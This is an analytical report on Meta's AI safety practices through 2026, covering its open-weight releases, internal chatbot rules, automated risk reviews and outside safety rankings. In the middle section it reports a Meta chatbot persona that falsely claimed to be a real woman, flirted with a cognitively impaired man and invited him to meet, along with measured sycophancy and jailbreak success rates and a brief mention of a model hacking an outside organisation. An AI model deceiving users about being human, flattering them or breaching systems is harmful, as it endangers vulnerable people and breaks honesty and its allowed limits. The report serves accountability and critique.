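Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, told Bloomberg that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). "Security" could refer to preventing dangerous uses or to protecting Meta's work from competitors, and "performance" is hardly a safety reason.

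By late October, Meta's choices formed a consistent pattern:

| Model | When | Weights | Position among Meta's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Private | The best at the time |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public | Weaker than Muse Spark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch | The best at the time |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | October 2026 | Public | Behind 1.3 and Muse Wonder |
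| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Private | More advanced than Muse Spark Open |

A careful company might run a model on its own servers for a while, learn how people misuse it, and publish the weights once it had improved the safeguards. Meta did have about two months of experience with 1.2 before publishing its weights.

A company that cared only about money could easily make the same choices, selling its best model and giving away an older one to attract developers. Meta has had a model to sell since it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside programmers in July, so Zuckerberg's 2024 business argument for openness no longer fits. The licences are also consistent with a commercial motive. Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Muse Spark Open comes with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", under which many but not all developers pay nothing.

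Keeping the newest model closed is therefore weak evidence of caution, since either safety or commerce could explain it. A company guided by safety would also keep an older model closed if it was still dangerous, whereas one guided by commerce would release it once it had lost most of its commercial value. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which may well be such a model. If the promised report shows that attackers gain little from retraining it, the release will look careful.

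Another possible motive for opening models is that the EU's AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork. Kitson connects the October release to this exemption, but Constantin points out that it does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the most capable ones tend to do. The exemption probably had little to do with the release of a model of this size.

### The case for publishing anyway

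Open weights let outsiders check a company's work. Researchers could download Meta's Llama Guard, which is how they discovered how much it misses. With Muse Spark Open, independent researchers can repeat the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss without needing Meta's permission or having to trust its account. Nobody outside the company can do that with Muse Wonder, and Kitson notes that Meta has not even published performance figures for it. However, this scrutiny comes after the release. If researchers find that a modest amount of retraining turns Muse Spark Open into a capable assistant for attackers, Meta can use the finding for its next model, but it can do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

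Supporters also argue that withholding a model achieves little when people can already download a comparable one from China. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, which doesn't rule out stronger ones from other countries. Meta's April tests also give the argument some support, since the best open model did almost as well as Muse Spark on the attack tasks.

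But according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the other two open models gave no useful help on any of the chemical tasks and helped on fewer than a third of the biological ones. So the help attackers could get for free depended heavily on one developer's decision to publish its model.

Models with similar totals can also have different strengths. Muse Spark helped on 8 of the 16 biological tasks and the best open model on 9. A person with both models would get help on 9 tasks if the 8 were all among the 9, and on all 16 if the two sets overlapped as little as possible. The totals alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a second model of equal ability would add nothing or a great deal.

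Wang argues, more politically, that open models will come to dominate AI and that their development should stay centred in the United States. According to Kitson, Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and sees foreign adoption of its core principles as a good outcome. This may be sound industrial policy, but it doesn't address the concern about misuse, because an attacker can download the model as easily as a developer can.

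Zuckerberg's worry about power is harder to dismiss. If only a few companies hold the most capable systems, everyone else depends on their good conduct, and open weights give people an alternative that no company can switch off. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg has suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta also keeps its most powerful model, Muse Wonder, secret, so its releases give people its second-best models at most. Releasing older models while withholding the best one is easier to defend on safety grounds than on the grounds Zuckerberg gives, and it works only if Meta is willing to keep an older model closed when it tests badly.

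## How Meta's AI products treated everyday harms

Meta's frameworks and weapons tests mostly concern disasters that have not happened. But Meta has also put chatbots into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where anyone aged 13 or over can talk to them. Because these chatbots are part of both its AI work and its social media platforms, they are a good test of whether Meta runs the two differently.

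### The rules for talking to children

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz about Meta's chatbots. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them with the other reporting on Meta that won a 2026 prize. Horwitz had seen "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot behavior was acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

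These rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's looks. The document included sample lines for romantic role play with a minor, though the rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Chatbots could also give false medical information, because no policy required them to be accurate. Meta let them write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The rules did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or inviting a user to meet.

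Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Perhaps the approvers did not read every example in such a long document. That would be carelessness rather than a deliberate choice, but Meta's specialist review would still have failed at its most basic task.

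Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules instead reflected Meta's wish to keep people talking to its chatbots. Two of them said Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Two anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a court finding, but if they are right, the behaviour that critics describe at Facebook also occurred in Meta's AI business, and critics do not need to infer it from Facebook's record.

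The second story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A chatbot called "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta, flirted with him on Messenger, assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. The chat began with a notice that the messages were generated by AI, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. Meta declined to comment on the death.

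This failure differed from the weapons-related ones Meta tests for, because Wongbandue had not tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. It also differed from most harm on Facebook, where Meta can point out that another user wrote the offending post. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that producing troubling material is morally and technically different from letting a user post it, although the law is unsettled.

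### What Meta and the authorities did next

Meta deleted the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. It kept the passages that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. It would not release the revised document. Four months after Wongbandue's death, the chatbot Big sis Billie was still proposing dates, this time to a Reuters reporter.

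Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the stories appeared and demanded Meta's records, as PPC Land's *Meta faces investigation over AI bots talking to kids inappropriately* reported. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Senator Markey urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots altogether, as he had in 2023. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children.

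Meta added protections for teenagers in stages. At the end of August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or inappropriate romance, and limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents block private chats with AI characters and see the topics their children discussed. In January 2026, shortly before a child-safety trial in New Mexico, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use the main assistant, Meta AI. It is unclear whether Meta had restored that access by late 2026.

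The suspension is the most impressive of these steps because it took a product away from users Meta wants to keep. But Meta acted only after journalists, senators and regulators got involved. Its response shows that pressure works on the company, but is poor evidence of what Meta does without outside scrutiny.

Meta's courtroom losses in 2026 came mainly from its older platforms. That August, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (Ruwitch, 2026) covered the four-state trial, which was also about those platforms. It is unclear what Hawley's investigation produced.

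### Fewer people reviewing new products

For years, Meta's human reviewers had to approve new features before the company could release them to billions of users. They checked whether a feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

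Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks for more feedback, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the automated system's decisions. However, the internal documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk, AI safety, and violent and false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that product managers are not judged on privacy and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was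 more sympathetic, saying that people can only do so much in the time available but that automated systems still need human checks.

How much the AI decides is also disputed. Meta's vice president of policy, Rob Sherman, said the company was "not using AI to make decisions on risk" and was using automation to apply rules experts had already settled, according to The HR Digest's *From Rapid Hiring Straight to Firing*. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) similarly describes AI filling in documents and helping with paperwork that used to take experts hours. If Sherman is right, the AI is less likely to make a strange judgment. But fixed rules can still miss a danger nobody has thought of, and fewer people are there to notice it.

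Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year, so even a small error rate matters. Suppose there are 30,000, Meta automates 90% of them, and the system misses a serious risk in 1% of those (all invented figures):

missed risks = 30,000 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 270 a year

Human reviewers also miss things, perhaps more often when they are rushed. Meta could settle the question by publishing its audit error rates from before and after the change.

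In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so the company needed fewer people. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk managers among those affected. The teams seem to have been the ones that helped Meta comply with its $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019.

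Radical Compliance finds Protti's explanation plausible, since Meta had grown chaotically and may have become better organised. The cuts were also small. According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, 3,000 people work mainly on privacy, and even if all the lost jobs were in that group, they would be about 3% of it. The change in who reviews a product by default probably matters more than the layoffs.

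Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta also cut 600 AI jobs at Superintelligence Labs in the same week, though it is unclear whether any of those employees worked on safety. Meta had already dissolved its Responsible AI division in late 2023. The team that studies catastrophic risks appears to have fared better. Meta credits more than 100 people in its April 2026 safety report on Muse Spark, several of whom had worked on CyberSecEval since 2023.

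### Whether the automated reviews cover frontier models

Meta probably does not use the automated reviews to rate how dangerous a frontier model is. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk are responsible for that rating, and they rely on specialised tests that a questionnaire could not replace. Before Muse Spark launched, they also consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

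In the 2026 Framework, Meta mentions a mandatory risk review for new launches "across the company", which should include products built on its models, such as Meta AI. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* describes the AI-assisted reviews as covering privacy, safety and security across Meta's products and features. A new feature for the assistant could therefore go through the largely automated process even though the underlying model had been through months of testing.

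The Framework does not prevent this. If Meta makes a "non-material" change to a frontier model, such as connecting it to a new tool, it presumes the model's risk rating stays the same and need not publish a new report. But small changes can matter a lot, as Meta found when its own standing instructions weakened Muse Spark's safeguards.

### The harms that the Framework leaves out

Both versions of the Framework cover only immediate or irremediable harms, so they leave out a chatbot that slowly makes lonely people lonelier and most of what critics accuse Instagram of doing. Meta concedes that some potentially catastrophic harms fall outside its criteria because they can "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes".

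There are good reasons for a boundary of this kind. A tester can find out in a week whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but it may take years of observing users to learn whether a chatbot makes them dependent. A company that watches for a gradual harm can also correct it along the way, while it can't reverse an epidemic. A framework that covered every possible harm would also be less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

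The problem is that the excluded harms are left to "other processes", which appear to include the privacy and integrity reviews that Meta has been automating. These processes have no public thresholds, and Meta has not promised to report on them. When Reuters asked about the chatbot rules, Meta's policy on biological weapons had been public for six months, but only people inside the company knew its policy on chatbots flirting with children.

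Meta's Frontier AI Framework lists at least one gradual harm, the slow loss of human oversight, as a subject for further work. This includes the possibility that people's skills fade as they come to depend on AI. Meta could study users' emotional dependence on chatbots in the same way, while acknowledging that it can't yet measure it.

### Content safety without numbers

The same boundary appears in the safety report on Muse Spark, which gives quantitative results for weapons and hacking but not for content safety. For content safety, which includes child safety, suicide and violent crime, Meta describes its methods and says that Meta AI met its requirements in every category.

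| | Catastrophic risks | Everyday content and teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public, with a log of changes | Internal; Meta would not release the 2025 revision |
| Required scores | Some examples published | Unpublished |
| Muse Spark's results | Published, including bad ones | "Met our requirements" |
| Who approved them | Two named positions | Legal, policy and engineering staff, for the 2025 chatbot rules |

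The methods sound reasonable. Meta tests each kind of input and output in many languages, uses prompts that it kept out of the model's training, and has an AI judge, checked against human ratings, decide which answers break the rules. It then calculates:

violation rate = answers that break the content policy / all answers tested

Meta adds stricter rules for users under 18 and tests the assistant against them separately. This safeguard is a clear improvement on the rules that Reuters found. But Meta sets its thresholds partly based on how competitors perform, so a pass may mean only that Meta AI is about as safe as other chatbots.

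Meta also uses statistical tests to decide whether a difference from a competitor is real. Suppose it gives Meta AI and a rival 500 prompts each about self-harm, and Meta AI's responses break the rules 10 times (2%) and the rival's 5 times (1%). These figures are invented. Meta AI's violation rate is twice as high, but if the two were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time, so the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Without the rates and the number of prompts, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's tests could detect a problem of this size.

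Meta points out that the industry has no agreed standards for these categories and that companies' policies differ, so comparisons could mislead. That justifies caution about ranking companies, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing. Meta did publish its refusal rate on its own set of chemical weapons requests, which also have no industry standard. When Meta announced the report in April, it said the report would contain "all of our evaluation results" and mentioned child safety among the policies it had tested. Readers have only Meta's assurance to rely on, and a jury in the New Mexico privacy case found that the company had lied wilfully, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

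Other figures in the report do bear on everyday harm. On FORTRESS, a public set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 13.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Muse Spark on its own showed it in 62.9% of cases, and the slower version of Meta AI in 50.1%, about the same as Claude. Wongbandue's daughter had similarly complained that Big sis Billie was giving her father "what he wants to hear".

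In 100 long interviews, Muse Spark never kept up a claim to be conscious, even when instructed to. That is encouraging, but Big sis Billie made a different false claim, that it was a woman with an apartment in New York. When Meta let two copies of Muse Spark talk freely to each other, the copies often expressed a longing for ordinary human life. Meta acknowledges that talk like this could persuade users that the model is suffering and affect their wellbeing. Its researchers therefore do consider these harms and publish some of their findings. The omission is narrower than it first appears, but it covers the categories in which Meta's record is worst.

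### A careful unit or the same company

One explanation is that Meta has a unit that handles catastrophic risks carefully, while the rest of the company has kept its old habits. The staff who test models for weapons risks are specialists, many with years of experience, and they publish results that embarrass Meta. The people who approved the chatbot rules had different jobs and a different idea of what was acceptable. On this reading, criticism based on Meta's social media record is right about its consumer products but mostly wrong about how it handles dangerous capabilities.

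A less generous reading is that the same chief executive and board, acting under the same incentives, decide how Meta handles both catastrophic risks and everyday harms, and that Meta is careful about catastrophes only because this has required little sacrifice so far. The chatbot affair fits both readings, since careless consumer products would be expected under either. The weapons tests do not separate the two either, because testing is a small sacrifice compared with cancelling a launch. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which caution about catastrophic risk required a large sacrifice.

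There are few of these, and they support different readings. Meta accepted a high rate of refusals on harmless cybersecurity questions even though they annoy users, which favours the first reading. The second is favoured by Meta's decisions to drop the word "stop" from its rules just as its models were becoming more dangerous, and to publish the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full safety report was ready.

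Scams are a useful comparison because Meta's AI and advertising businesses both deal with them. Meta's Framework treats large-scale fraud by AI as a potential catastrophe, and Meta AI refused 99.9% of requests for help manipulating people in this way. In late 2024, Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, according to documents in the stories that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint. In early 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said the 10% estimate was too high and that the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

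Meta was strict about refusing to write scammers' messages, which costs it almost nothing. Turning away scammers' ads costs it revenue, and Meta limited how much it would give up to do so. AI also competed directly with this safety work for computing power. By 2023, Meta was devoting so much to AI and virtual reality that it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers.

Zuckerberg's reported part in these decisions also favours the second reading. Besides the complaint about boring chatbots, a document from late 2024 mentions "follow-up from Zuck" as one reason Meta asked a team fighting Chinese scam ads to pause its work. The team had cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China, but by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. If the chief executive steps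 in when safety work slows growth, a separate unit offers little protection, because he could also step in when a weapons-risk test result threatened an important launch.

The second reading therefore seems somewhat more likely, although Meta has not yet faced the decision that would settle it. That reading still leaves some room for hope, because a company that responds to costs will behave better when carelessness becomes expensive. When Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers, and Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96%. The maximum fine in California for a violation of Meta's own frontier safety framework is less than Taiwan's threatened fine for six ads.

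## How outside assessors rank Meta against other AI developers

Meta's rivals also publish safety frameworks and test their models, so doing the same is weak evidence that Meta is careful. How well Meta does these things compared with its rivals matters more.

Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit and six that promised to but did not, including France's Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published one, so publishing a framework does not set Meta apart from its main American rivals.

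The frameworks also have similar contents. In March 2025, METR found every common element in Meta's except a timetable for testing. By December, METR credited Meta with all nine, although Meta had not yet replaced the 2025 Framework, so METR probably read the same text more generously. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 also had all nine. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting development, a commitment to thoroughly elicit models' capabilities and a testing timetable. METR records only whether an element is present, but three other groups give scores.

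### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the fourth edition, published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire, which Meta answered. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

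| Company | First edition (2024) | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

Meta came last of six developers in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and sixth of eight in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported its rise to fourth in July. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI's score collapsed and that of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta's own score rose by a modest 0.22 points, which leaves it well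 behind Google DeepMind.

The July edition does take Meta's first preparedness report into account. The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, and the material it gave the experts summarises Meta's tests of Muse Spark and its "high" rating for chemical and biological risk. The effect on Meta's grade for risk assessment was small:

| Area | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | Anthropic, July | OpenAI, July | Google DeepMind, July | xAI, July |
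|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | B+ | B- | B- | D |

Meta's best grade was for its new framework. The reviewers praised its threat modelling but objected that Meta, like its rivals, had weakened its promise to pause. Their complaint of "thresholds undisclosed" is too harsh, since the 2026 Framework includes example scores for both hacking ability and safeguards. They also criticized the board's lack of power over releases, which Zuckerberg's August plan for a board committee would partly address.

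On governance, the reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. On information sharing, the institute found that Meta published neither the standing instructions for its models nor a description of how they should behave. So the model specification Meta promised in April had not appeared by early June.

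Only Meta's grade for current harms fell. The drop may partly reflect the indicators the institute had added for safety incidents and military use. But one reviewer also called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited the $375 million verdict in New Mexico, which concerned Meta's social media platforms. Holding both the verdict and this grade against Meta could therefore count the verdict twice.

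Fortunately, it makes little difference to the ranking. By the institute's grade boundaries, a D- is worth between 0.7 and 1.0, so without this area Meta's average would be:

(6 × 1.32 − score for current harms) / 5 ≈ 1.4

Meta would still be fourth, well below Google DeepMind and well above everyone else.

### SaferAI's ratings of written frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades only what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues did the grading there, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

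| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Meta came fourth of twelve. G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Meta did well at describing the disasters it wants to prevent, but badly at explaining who inside the company would prevent them. It scored 10% for its measures against theft of its models, compared with 74% for Amazon, which described its security in nearly three pages.

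Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind means very little. The study gives Meta's score for analysing risks as 27% in its tables but 30% in one passage of the text. Since the four parts count equally, that discrepancy alone changes Meta's overall score by 0.75 points.

The longer trend is also hard to interpret. SaferAI's score for Meta rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Between those two scores, Meta published its first framework, but SaferAI also stopped counting other documents such as model cards and research papers.

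These marks are for the 2025 Framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Under the 2025 study's criteria, Meta's revised Framework should have gained marks for putting numbers on its safeguards, an area where no company had scored above 10%. It should also have lost some marks for dropping the word "stop".

### Stanford's transparency index

Meta has become less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. (Alexander Wan of Berkeley is not the Wan who led one of Meta's CyberSecEval studies.) Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, to about 30. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Among the six companies included in all three editions of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. It still scored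 higher than xAI, which received 14.

The researchers had rewritten many of the questions since 2024, so scores from different years are hard to compare. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic faced the same new questions and lost far fewer points than Meta. Mistral lost more than Meta, dropping 37 points.

Some of Meta's lost points look pedantic. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which lists Meta's marks for Llama 4, gives no credit for energy use because Meta reported power in watts instead of total energy. Meta had also disclosed 7.38 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts per chip, and multiplying the two gives roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours. Other gaps are more serious. Meta did not name its sources of licensed data or say how it pays the people who produce training data.

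Only about a quarter of the index's questions concern risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability, and the 2025 edition came out before Meta's first preparedness report. A company can be secretive about its training data and still test carefully for weapons risks. However, Meta's fall in the index does weaken its claim to be unusually open. Meta published Llama 4's weights, which is worth one point out of 100, but still finished below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

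Wan and colleagues noticed that Meta and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. They suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. Companies may treat safety disclosures the same way, disclosing just enough to keep up with their competitors.

### The EU code and the Paris Call

Meta has also refused commitments that its rivals accepted. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how. On 10 July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to fill this gap. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

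Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, although Google said it was also concerned that the code could slow AI in Europe.

Meta's refusal to sign has some justification. Meta still has to obey the Act, and a company that doubts it can keep a promise is right not to make it, especially if a court has since found that the company repeated promises it could not keep. But xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta could have done the same.

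The safety chapter would have bound Meta where its own rules are loosest, since signatories must define risk tiers that are "measurable", according to METR. A year after Meta refused to sign, the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to make its thresholds measurable. The refusal outweighs the credit Meta gets for publishing a framework, because its closest rivals all accepted at least the safety chapter.

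Meta's absence from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security matters much less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the declaration on 9 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a careless company could easily have signed it. Google, which outranks Meta on the AI Safety Index, did not sign either.

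### How far to trust the scorecards

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it cannot judge how well companies protect their models from theft. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its test results. This omission did not lower the score of xAI's framework.

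SaferAI also checks whether a commitment exists without judging its quality. Under the 2026 Framework, a model can pass one test of its safeguards while giving unsafe answers to 60% of disguised requests about biological weapons. A company with that standard could score higher than one with no numerical standard, even if the second company's models were much harder to misuse.

Reputation may affect the grades too. The AI Safety Index's experts know which company they are grading, and they assess frameworks under SaferAI's four headings. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, but SaferAI marked Meta higher than Google DeepMind under three of the four. The experts may have cared most about the fourth, reducing risks, where Google DeepMind was ahead. They may also have given the company credit for its safety research, or trusted it more. AI Lab Watch, a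 separate project covering a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral either. It campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit it. Meta could hardly endorse such a call while superintelligence is its stated goal, though OpenAI is in much the same position. The outside panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, but not over what companies are graded on.

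Anthropic leads both safety rankings and keeps its models' weights private. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for whether a company stops people from training away a model's safeguards. Nobody can guarantee this once the weights are public. That is a fair concern, but no scorecard gives much credit for the independent testing that open weights allow.

The July index's evidence also stops before the most informative events of 2026: Muse Spark 1.1's hack of an outside organisation and Meta's publication of the weights of Muse Spark Open without the full safety report. Meta does not seem to have replied publicly to its grades.

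Meta places fourth in both safety rankings for its written safety work, probably higher than a reader who knew only the court cases about Facebook and Instagram would expect. On current harms, the part of the AI Safety Index closest to the platform record, it ties for sixth of nine, which is about what that reader would expect. Fourth place is also less impressive than it sounds, because four of the five companies below Meta in the July index had published no safety framework.
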